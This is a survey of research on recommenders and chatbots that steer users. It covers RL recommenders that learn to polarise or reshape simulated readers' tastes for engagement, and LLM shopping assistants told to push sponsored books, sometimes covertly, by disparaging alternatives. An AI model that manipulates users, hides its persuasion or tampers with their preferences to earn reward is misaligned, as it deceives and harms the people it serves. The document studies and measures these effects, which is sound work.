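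Commitment is a strong assumption for a commercial recommender. A company can edit its ranking weights at any time, as X has done, and outsiders can't verify a policy if parts of the system are missing from the published code. Without commitment, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and never convict.

### What one more message is worth

Sometimes an adviser has fewer messages than it could use. A shop may have one "top pick" badge, and a bank may have five grades for borrowers. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) shows that if a committed adviser's worst possible payoff is set at zero, a (*k* + 1)st message adds at most 2/(*k* − 1) times the payoff with *k* messages, for any *k* of 2 or more. Here *k* is the number of messages (*m* in the earlier sections), not the number of actions. The third message therefore adds at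 most 200%, the sixth at most 50%, and the 102nd at most 2%.

This again holds because messages can be merged. Take the best policy with *k* + 1 messages and merge the two that contribute least to the adviser's payoff. Together they contribute at most 2/(*k* + 1) of the total, and the merged message contributes at least zero, so the adviser keeps at least (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the payoff with *k* messages. Rearranging gives the bound.

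A hotel example, using probabilities from Aybas and Turkel, shows how the payoff can grow. Exactly one of three hotels suits a traveller. The chances are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The traveller books a hotel only if at least 80% sure it is the right one, and the site earns 1 from any booking.

| Messages | Best policy for the site | Travellers who book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message carries no information | 0% |
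| 2 | Recommend A whenever it is right and a quarter of the time when it isn't; otherwise recommend nothing | 62.5% |
| 3 | Name the right hotel every time | 100% |
| 4 | No improvement is possible | 100% |

Here the third message helps both the travellers and the site. It would not help the site if travellers needed to be only 70% sure before booking, because two messages would already get everyone to book. The site would recommend A or B to the travellers those hotels suit, and split the travellers suited to C between the two recommendations so that each was right 75% of the time. A third message would let the site recommend C to the travellers it suits, but the site would earn no more by doing so.

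The bound is exact in some cases. Suppose there are four hotels, with chances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and travellers need to be 90% sure. A third of travellers book when there are two messages and all of them book when there are three, a gain of exactly 200%. The gain from each added message doesn't always shrink. In one of Aybas and Turkel's examples, each message from the third to the seventh adds 1/8 to the payoff, but the eighth adds 1/4 because it removes the last group of users who would have done nothing.

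For real-world evidence, Aybas and Turkel cite Chen and Tsai, who found that Amazon's Buy Box, the default offer on a product page, steered shoppers away from the best offers and towards ones that used Amazon's own delivery service. Aybas and Turkel's model predicts this, since an adviser with one prominent message should make it only as accurate as it needs to be. But a shop would have the same incentive if its customers never thought about its motives, so the finding doesn't show that shoppers reason as the model assumes.

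### Why advice can't move fully rational drivers

A recommender with many users can also coordinate them. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each person which action to take. Everyone knows how the mediator chooses, and nobody can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

Such advice can help everyone. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) gives the example of a bar that is pleasant only when half the town is there. Going costs 2 if the bar is empty or full and 0 if it is half full, while staying at home costs 1. Without advice, the average cost is 1 in every equilibrium. A mediator can lower it by telling everyone to stay at home on a third of nights and sending a random half of the town to the bar on the others. People who hear "go" know that the bar will be half full. People who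 hear "stay" can't tell which kind of night it is. The two kinds are equally likely for them, so going would cost them 1 on average, the same as staying. No one gains by disobeying, and if everyone obeys, the average cost falls to 2/3.

Roads are different because more traffic never makes them faster. Take two identical roads whose delay equals the share of drivers on them. Suppose an app sends 70% of drivers to road A on half of all days and 30% on the other half. More people hear "take A" on the days when A is crowded, so a driver who hears it should conclude that there is a 70% chance that A is crowded. The expected delay is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on A and 0.42 on B, so the driver takes B. The same reasoning applies to any uneven split, so drivers will follow only advice that produces the equilibrium they would have reached without it.

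Koessler and colleagues prove this for large congestion games in general, provided that delays rise with traffic, drivers know the road conditions, and no single driver affects total traffic. Under these conditions, every correlated equilibrium is a random mixture of ordinary equilibria, which all have the same delays. In the Braess network, the shortcut is never slower than the other routes, so all the drivers would still take it however many signals the app had.

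Carissimo and colleagues point out that, if this described real traffic, route advice could never change anyone's route, yet Google Maps and Waze clearly do. They conclude that drivers are not the rational players of the theory, and study Q-learners instead. But a perfectly rational driver may also follow an app, because it can report an accident ahead that the driver usually doesn't know about. Koessler and colleagues show that their result fails when conditions are uncertain, because the advice then carries information about the roads. The success of navigation apps is therefore weak evidence that meaningless signals would work on people.

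The theorem also implies that in a large group of no-regret learners, who need not be rational from the start, the average delay approaches the equilibrium delay. For congestion games with known conditions, this supports the conjecture by Carissimo and colleagues that recommendations can't steer such learners.

### Advisers that learn while users reason

The cheap talk results assume both sides have already reached an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) instead studies an adviser that is a Q-learner, which adjusts its messages according to reward. The user is rational and always knows the algorithm's current policy, but doesn't try to train it. The simulations use 21 messages and 21 possible facts, represented by evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

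If the algorithm's goal matches the user's, it learns to be very informative even if it starts with meaningless messages. Whenever its messages settle, they deliver at least 98% of the gain that perfect information would bring. The algorithm rarely reaches 100%, partly because it keeps trying random messages. A user who knows this discounts every message a little, and the algorithm learns to exaggerate to make up for it.

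If the algorithm does better when the user's action is higher than the facts justify, its messages never settle. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the partition equilibria is stable for such an algorithm once the gap between the two sides' ideal actions exceeds half the distance between neighbouring values of the facts. The algorithm uses the same message for all the highest values. For lower values, it keeps learning to send the message that used to stand for a slightly higher value, and the user keeps adjusting. Eventually the algorithm sends the lowest message only in random trials, so the user takes it to mean an average value. The algorithm then learns to use that message for middling values, and the cycle repeats.

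This constant inflation resembles the contest between the algorithm and the loan manager, but here the messages still convey information. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better on average than in the best partition equilibrium. A learning adviser may therefore benefit from having more than two messages, even when a fully strategic adviser could make only two credible.

The result depends on users keeping up with every change in the algorithm's language. Calvano and colleagues expect less information to get through if users adapt more slowly than the algorithm does, and they suggest that communication might even collapse into babbling. Real users can't see their recommender's policy, so the slower case seems closer to ordinary recommenders.

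### Users who consult a second AI

A suspicious user who can't decode the advice can still ask for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose users sometimes also consult a personal AI assistant. The user's decision is a weighted average of their own initial guess, the adviser's recommendation and, if they asked for it, the assistant's answer. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer, perhaps by asking the same assistant the same question, but doesn't know whether a particular user will consult it.

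Suppose a used camera is worth $80. The user guesses $80 and the assistant would also say $80, but a seller's recommender aims for a valuation of $100. The user gives equal weight to their own guess and the recommender's figure, and twice that weight to the assistant's. The seller's best recommendations are then as follows.

| Chance that the user asks the assistant | Recommended valuation | User's valuation without the assistant | User's valuation with the assistant | Average squared miss from $100 |
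|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120 | $100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | $128 | $104 | $92 | 40 |
| 67% | $133 | $107 | $93 | 44 |
| 100% | $160 | – | $100 | 0 |

If a user always consults the honest assistant, the recommender exaggerates enough to cancel the assistant's answer, and the user ends up at $100, where the seller wants them. The seller loses most when the user may or may not consult the assistant, and in this example the loss peaks when the chance of consultation is two in three. The seller also loses more if users trust the assistant more or if the assistant's answer is harder to predict.

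This depends on a user who would average in a valuation of $160 without wondering where it came from. Liu and Sinchaisri state that their user does not decode the adviser's message strategically, so the user is closer to the loan manager with a fixed habit than to the traveller in the cheap talk example. How far the recommender can exaggerate also matters more than the number of recommendations, since a recommender limited to five stars can't offset a lukewarm second opinion by giving eight.

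Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course. When advice from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI" appeared together, participants gave the enterprise advice a weight of 0.37, the personal advice 0.28, and their own first guess 0.35. In some rounds, the enterprise advice was adjusted to err by as much as the personal advice but in the opposite direction, so that averaging the two would cancel the errors. Final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 in those rounds, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher. The target in the game was the correct answer, so the adjustment was meant to help participants, but a seller could use the same method with a different target.

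Small obstacles also kept people from getting a second opinion. Participants obtained the personal AI's advice in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code to see it, and in 25% when the code had ten characters. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time. An adviser that can tell these groups apart faces much less of the uncertainty that limits it in the model.

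### Extra recommendations against each kind of user

A larger set of possible recommendations can increase an adviser's power to steer a user who learns from experience. When users reason about the adviser, their beliefs about its aims and policy usually affect that power more than the number of recommendations it can choose from.

| User | What extra recommendations add | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
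| Responds by a fixed rule | More decisions within reach, or finer control over them | The range of the response rule |
| Learns from experience, as a Q-learner does | A better chance that some recommendation leads to the target, and spare signals to rotate | The adviser has to know which one works, and uninformative signals lose their effect if the user's estimates settle |
| Reasons about an adviser that can't commit | Nothing beyond the number of credible intervals | The gap between the two sides' interests |
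| Reasons about an adviser that has committed to a policy | At most 2/(*m* − 1) times the payoff with *m* messages, and nothing once there are as many messages as actions | The user's beliefs have to justify each action |
| Drives rationally in heavy traffic with known conditions | Nothing | Advice has to match an equilibrium |
| Reasons about an adviser that is still learning | Possibly more detail than a fixed equilibrium allows, according to simulations | The user has to keep up with changes in the messages |
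| Averages the advice with a second AI's answer | Room to exaggerate, if the new recommendations are more extreme | Uncertainty about whether the user will ask and what the AI will say |

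## Recommenders that change what users want

In the earlier models, drivers and travellers can change their beliefs about which option is best, but not what they want from it. A driver whom an app has misled about a shortcut still wants a short trip. A recommender can also change what people want, for example by giving someone a taste for a kind of video they used to skip. Such a preference shift can be profitable for a company that measures success by engagement, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

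### When a worse first recommendation pays

Suppose a viewer would watch a documentary for 30 minutes tonight, but a soap opera for only 20. Those 20 minutes would give the viewer a taste for soap operas, so tomorrow they would watch one for 50 minutes. The documentary would not change their tastes.

A recommender with a one-step objective picks the documentary because that maximises tonight's viewing. A recommender that maximises a discounted sum also counts tomorrow's viewing, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The totals below use the invented numbers and γ = 0.9.

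| Shown tonight | Minutes tonight | Minutes tomorrow | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 30 | 30 | 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 |
| Soap opera | 20 | 50 | 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65 |

The soap opera loses 10 minutes tonight and gains 20 tomorrow, so it has the higher sum whenever γ is above 0.5.

No designer has to intend this. A recommender that is itself a Q-learner can arrive at this choice by trial and error. With future rewards counted, the update given earlier becomes

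*q* ← *q* + α(*r* + γ × best next entry − *q*)

With enough trials, the entry for showing the soap opera tonight approaches 65 and the entry for the documentary approaches 57. The formula doesn't represent the fact that tomorrow's 50 minutes depend on a change in the user's taste. The engineers chose only to reward viewing time and to include future viewing in the calculation.

One-step systems can shift preferences too. If the soap opera would hold the viewer for 35 minutes tonight, a one-step recommender would choose it over the documentary regardless of tomorrow's 50 minutes, and the viewer's tastes would change in the same way. Restricting a recommender to one step therefore removes the incentive to give up engagement now to change the user, but it doesn't prevent the change.

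### A recommender that polarised simulated readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use a causal diagram to show where the incentive comes from. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs to include users' interests, although the system never observes them. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect the later clicks that the system receives as reward.

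Such a path lets a system learn to change people for reward, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. To test whether a system does this, they would compare it with the system that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' interests. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system exploits user tampering. This comparison resembles the retraining test for intent described earlier.

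Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A Q-learning recommender showed a simulated reader 30 articles in turn and received a reward for each click. The "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Citing research on social media, the researchers also built in a polarising effect, in which an article from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

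With partisan readers, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side they were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them articles from the opposing side, even though these drew few clicks. In the second half it showed them articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on. It did not do this to centrists, whom it had no way of polarising. The same phases appeared with reader profiles not used in training.

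A rough calculation shows why the opposing articles came early. Showing the strong-left reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose doing so also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%. Each of those articles then gains 0.04 expected clicks, so the recommender recovers the loss after eight of them. With only five articles left, polarising the reader would reduce the total expected clicks.

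The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit a polarising effect if one exists. It is not evidence that real readers respond this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the effect and call their model greatly simplified.

They also tried a cruder policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then used only the source with the best record. It earned similar rewards. They take this as a sign that the algorithm learns to tamper even when other policies would do about as well. But ten random choices among three sources include three or four opposing articles on average, so this policy also polarised readers, by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much engagement a recommender would lose if it polarised nobody.

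One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original interests, rather than for actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if a user became interested in politics independently of the system, the model would be out of date and the system would keep withholding political articles. A better remedy would have to distinguish the changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

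### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict, before a recommender goes live, how it would change users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network learns to infer the preferences that would explain those choices and to predict how those preferences will change. Designers can then test a new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

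Carroll and colleagues judge the result against two baselines, the preferences users started with and the preferences users would develop if they saw random recommendations ("natural shifts"). They measure how much the items a user chose would have been worth to someone with the baseline preferences. Their penalised recommender maximises the sum of the items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

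They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. Users also tended to drift towards tastes they expected the system to serve well. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained and tested with full knowledge of how these users change.

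| Recommender | Worth under current preferences | Worth under initial preferences | Worth under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender produced 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but with items that would have been worth nothing to the users as they were at the start. It drove most users into one small region of the circle. The one-step recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

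With the penalty, the long-run recommender left people much closer to both baselines. The penalty also cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. Compared with the ordinary one-step recommender, engagement was only about 8% lower.

In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run recommenders on that model, the penalised version still did far better, with the three values totalling 15.5, compared with 3.4 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure, while its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right. An auditor using the model would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

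The method has other weaknesses. Random recommendations are only a stand-in for having no recommender, and the penalty discourages any change that the baselines don't include, even one the user would welcome. Choosing a baseline doesn't settle the ethical question of which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable preference shift occurs in practice.

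### Counting clicks on original favourites

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a score for how much a ranking's clicks come from items users did not originally favour. Before receiving any recommendations, each simulated user sees every item on its own. The user's chance of clicking an item is their initial preference for it, and the items they are most likely to click are their favourites. A neutral ranking lists items in order of initial preference.

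The score compares another ranking with the neutral one. It combines the fall in the share of clicks that go to favourites with the rise in the click rate:

score = exp(fall in favourites' share + rise in click rate)

Each change is the difference between the values under the two rankings, divided by their sum. A change in the opposite direction counts as zero. Suppose users click on 20% of items under the neutral ranking, and 80% of those clicks go to favourites. Under another ranking, they click on 25% of items, and 60% of the clicks go to favourites. The fall in the favourites' share is 0.20/1.40 = 0.14 and the rise in the click rate is 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, so the score is about 1.29, where 1 means no manipulation.

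Zhu and colleagues applied this to a model trained to imitate human clicks, using 35,000 search queries. A ranking that maximised clicks raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2%, while the favourites' share fell from 84% to 55%. Three trained algorithms fell in between, with click rates of about 20% and shares of 72% to 75%. In general, they resembled the click-maximising ranking more closely when more of their training data came from it. A company that trains a new recommender on an old one's records may therefore unknowingly reproduce the old one's effects.

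A recommender can draw clicks away from the option a user prefers by adding a decoy. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a traveller chooses between a fast, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one, and slightly prefers the fast one. Their model assumes that people avoid options that compare badly with the alternatives on time or price. In this model, a traveller who looks at both options picks the fast trip 39% of the time and the slow one 35%. When the recommender adds a third trip that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one, the fast trip's share falls to 24% and the cheap trip's to 33%, while the decoy gets 18%. The cheap trip looks better beside the decoy, while the fast trip now looks expensive compared with two alternatives.

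But if the decoy were removed, this traveller would prefer the fast trip again. The score therefore measures changes in what people choose from a particular list, whether or not their tastes have changed. To measure lasting changes, Zhu and colleagues compare a user's ranked list of favourites before and after several rounds of recommendations. They score the shift from 0 for identical lists to 1 for completely different ones. In their simulations, recommenders that used people's recent behaviour caused larger shifts. The size of a shift depends on how much weight the measure gives to the top of the list. For example, swapping only the top two items in a long list gives a shift of 0.5 with one setting and 0.1 with another.

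The score can also count an improvement as manipulation. If a ranking attracts more clicks and the favourites' share stays the same, the score still rises above 1, even though Zhu and colleagues say manipulation requires a change in preferences. They also assume that behaviour reveals what a person wants at that moment, so a click that the user regrets a minute later counts the same as one that leads to a new favourite author.

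### Barrier to exit on Amazon

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of preference shift among real customers in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Rystrøm used a measure from earlier work by Rakova and Chowdhury, the "barrier to exit", which represents how much effort it takes readers to show through their ratings that they have lost interest in a category such as thrillers.

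The reader's score for the category in each period is the sum of the books' ratings, each multiplied by how well the book fits the category. The normal range runs from two standard deviations below the average of the reader's recent scores to two above it. When the reader's score goes from above this range to below it, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades, after allowing for how many ratings people gave. This seems to fit the theory that companies profit from making customers predictable, but Rystrøm says the study provides no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender relies heavily on purchases and browsing, which the data don't include. The data also don't show which books Amazon recommended, so the trend could come from changes in the catalogue or in who writes reviews.

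The measure also covers only about 50,000 of some 15 million users, because it exists only for readers who gave many ratings and whose interest in a category fell. Readers who never leave a category have no barrier value, so any whom recommendations had trapped completely would be missing from the data instead of raising the average.

Other evidence from real users is mixed. Rystrøm describes a 2014 study in which Nguyen and colleagues examined MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. The films users encountered became slightly less varied over time, but less so for people who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't. A trend towards narrower viewing therefore does not by itself show that a recommender caused it.

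Random assignment would help separate changes in taste from the effect of what was on display. If the groups in the Netflix experiment described earlier all saw the same screen for a while afterwards, any remaining differences in what they watched would be evidence that their tastes had changed.

### What users can still get recommended

Even if people's tastes stay broad, a recommender may stop offering them some of what they like. Reachability, in the earlier sense of users' control over the system, is a way to check for this.

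*Recommendations and User Agency* shows how an accurate recommender may be unable to recommend some items to anyone. Suppose it scores films by how funny they are: 3 for a farce, 1 for a gentle comedy and −2 for a tragedy. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies the film's score by a number for the user's taste, then recommends the film with the highest result. Users with a positive number get the farce and those with a negative number get the tragedy, so nobody can get the gentle comedy, however they change their ratings.

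Real models describe films with many numbers, or dimensions, but the problem is similar. A film can come top only if it lies at a corner of the shape that encloses all the films. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, an audit of 10,681 films on MovieLens confirmed only about 60% as reachable in a model with 16 dimensions. With 256 or 512 dimensions, it confirmed about 99%. The unconfirmed films tended to be less popular.

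Larger models also require more input from users, who may have to control as many ratings as the model has dimensions to be sure they can get any available film recommended. When people could rate only five new films, the smaller models gave them more control.

Many recommenders also include some randomness. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) therefore measures the highest chance a user can give themselves of seeing a particular item. Suppose a service shows its top choice 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of 1,000 other films at random. A user who can make a film the top choice can raise their chance of seeing it to 90%, but otherwise the chance stays at 0.01%.

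Curmei and colleagues also prove that accuracy and reachability need not conflict. Their solution is to add one dimension, which would work as follows for the three films above.

| Film | Original number | Added number | Score for a user at (1, 0) | Score for a user at (1, 2.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farce | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gentle comedy | 1 | 2.83 | 1 | 9 |
| Tragedy | −2 | 2.24 | −2 | 4.3 |

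Every user starts with 0 in the new dimension, so the original predictions stay the same. But a user whose ratings move them to 2.83 in that dimension now gets the gentle comedy. This works as long as users can rate a varied enough set of films.

Reachability gives an upper limit on what a person could achieve, and it assumes that they know exactly which ratings to change. It also can't detect a preference shift. The viewer who acquired a taste for soap operas might be able to get documentaries recommended again by changing three ratings, but might no longer want them.

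### Attempts to redirect a recommender

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested whether users could redirect a recommender without seeing inside it. They used software agents run by language models as the users, and set up the recommenders themselves with public data on films and toys. Their method starts with 100 agents, groups those that behave alike, and merges each group's experience into a better strategy, leaving 26 agents.

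In one task, the agents tried to bring up as many items as possible from a target category. After 200 rounds, the best method had found about 55% of the targets and had stopped improving. That figure pools the discoveries of all the agents, so a single user would probably find fewer. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 19.6% of war films but only 6.8% of film noir, a category with just 44 titles. They had also found only 6.4% of the 471 romance films, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these are too varied for the system to treat as one group.

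In another task, agents with a strong established interest tried to move the system towards an opposing one. The recommendations kept favouring the established interest at first, then changed direction at about the ninth round. In a third task, the agents tried to get the system to recommend less popular items. They made some early progress, but after 40 rounds every method was still finding few of them.

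Zhou and colleagues conclude that, for nearly half the target items, the recommender can't reliably link a user's behaviour to the item. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a better strategy might have reached more of them. Its result is a minimum for what users could reach, while the calculation by Curmei and colleagues gives a maximum. The agents also pursued their targets more consistently than most people could.

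### When users click on what they don't want

Redirecting a recommender is harder for people who can't resist the content they are trying to avoid. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. In Shirali's model, the listener decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they listen. The service observes this behaviour and recommends whatever brings the most listening.

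Suppose the listener plays the singer's songs for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 5. If they always accept calm music, the service gets more listening time from recommending it only if they accept the singer's songs less than a quarter of the time, since 0.25 × 20 = 5. The listener therefore has to turn down more than three out of four offers of songs they would enjoy, in the hope of better recommendations later.

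Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users with less foresight end up following the service's objective instead of redirecting it. A possible remedy in the model is to let users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button. They then need much less foresight, because they can show disinterest without having to stop listening.

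These results are purely theoretical. The model keeps the listener's interests fixed during a session, so it describes a recommender that mistakes temptation for what the user wants, not one that changes what the user wants. The laboratory experiment on strategic users described earlier offers some support, since participants adjusted their behaviour to influence later suggestions. It is less clear that people would give up content they enjoy for long enough to make the difference Shirali's model requires.

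### Reliance on the adviser

Advice can also change how much people depend on it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a formal model to show that an adviser rewarded for approval can gain by making a user more reliant on it when the relationship is long.

The routing experiment and the forecasting game described earlier provide only indirect evidence about this. People in the routing experiment kept following the advice, but the experimenters had encouraged them to. In the forecasting game, having to type a code deterred many people from getting a second opinion, so convenience may keep people with one adviser even if that adviser does nothing to make them rely on it.

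Neither result shows that reliance grows with use or that it leaves people less able to choose for themselves. To find out, researchers could give some people an adviser for several months, withdraw it, and compare their choices with those of people who never had one.

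## Experiments with chatbots that recommend products

Researchers can measure the effect of advice on a single choice more easily than lasting changes in taste, because they can randomly assign people to different advisers. Before language models, such experiments mostly studied rankings and anchoring, in which a predicted rating pulls people's own ratings towards it. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test with a chatbot. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant instructed to favour one of them without lying. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The steering had a smaller but still significant effect on the 61% of participants who noticed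 it.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a more realistic shop in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it displayed and marked them as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

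One group used a search page that put two unlabeled sponsored books at the top of every ten results. In the chat placement group, the model fetched five books at a time, put the sponsored one first and used each book's original description. The persuasion group saw the same screen, but the model had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the last group, the model had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

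| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

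Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate for search placement did not differ significantly from that, nor did the rate for chat placement differ significantly from the rate for search, so a conversational format did little by itself. Persuasion had a large effect. If 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, and persuasion put none of them off, it redirected about half of the rest. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

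With the labels and warning, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that disclosure has no effect, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups also took part in separate runs, in January and February 2026. But even after a 12-point fall, almost half of the participants would still choose a sponsored book.

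After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% reported bias, but those who did were usually right about the books (80.1%). In the hidden persuasion group, 14.6% reported bias. The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% looks strangely low, since labels on the screen had identified the sponsored books. Some participants may have seen the labels but not counted open promotion as bias.

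### How the chatbots made the case

Salvi and colleagues also coded the tactics in the chatbots' descriptions. In the persuasion group, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They undersold books without a sponsor by giving them caveats or warnings 55 points more often and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

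Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a ban on provable falsehoods would not have prevented most of this persuasion. The models did more often make claims about a book's reception that the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute.

Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model disparaged the alternatives. This doesn't prove that the disparagement caused the choice, because the models adapted their tactics to each person. A reader who showed interest in a sponsored book, for instance, may have prompted a more one-sided reply. Still, the pattern suggests that auditors should read what a chatbot writes about the products it doesn't promote.

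Hiding the persuasion made the models more even-handed. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personal appeals halved. Concealment therefore reduced the sponsor's influence by about 20 points, but hidden persuasion still led users to choose sponsored products far more often than placement did.

### What keeping the book says about harm

Before learning the purpose of the study, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasion genuinely convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken the cash. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, as the lack of a significant decline in one measured outcome.

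The cautious reading is better, partly because the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. With about 400 people per group, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 7 percentage points in the share who keep their book. Persuasion led 39 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than search placement did. If each of those 39 had become 10 points less likely to keep their book, the share for the whole group would have fallen by only 3.9 points.

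The $1 offer is also a coarse measure of value. A person persuaded to choose a book worth $3 to them instead of one worth $6 would keep either book rather than take the $1. And participants hadn't read the books yet, so a chatbot that raised false hopes could lead them to keep a book they would later regret choosing.

The experiment's design kept harm low. Sponsored books were chosen at random from the results that best matched the request, so on average they were as suitable as the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote something less suitable. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book, though the books cost $7.40 on average, so the choice of book probably mattered little to them. People may resist being steered more when the decision is important to them, such as choosing a mortgage.

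The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a reaction against manipulation. The share fell equally in the labelled group, which supports their interpretation, because those participants had already had the chance to learn which books were sponsored. They had not been told that the study was about manipulation.

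None of this settles whether the persuasion was wrongful, because a reader who is happy with a book may still have received a slanted account of the alternatives.

### Choices with harmful options

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 participants make choices on behalf of an imaginary user with a written list of needs. Some worked on three purchases and the others on three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each purchase or problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a pre-order product resembling a scam, an overpriced model with needless features, and a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the user's budget.

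Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to one of three agents running on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. The neutral agent aimed to benefit the user. The manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same goal as the manipulative agent, and also had a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality scores.

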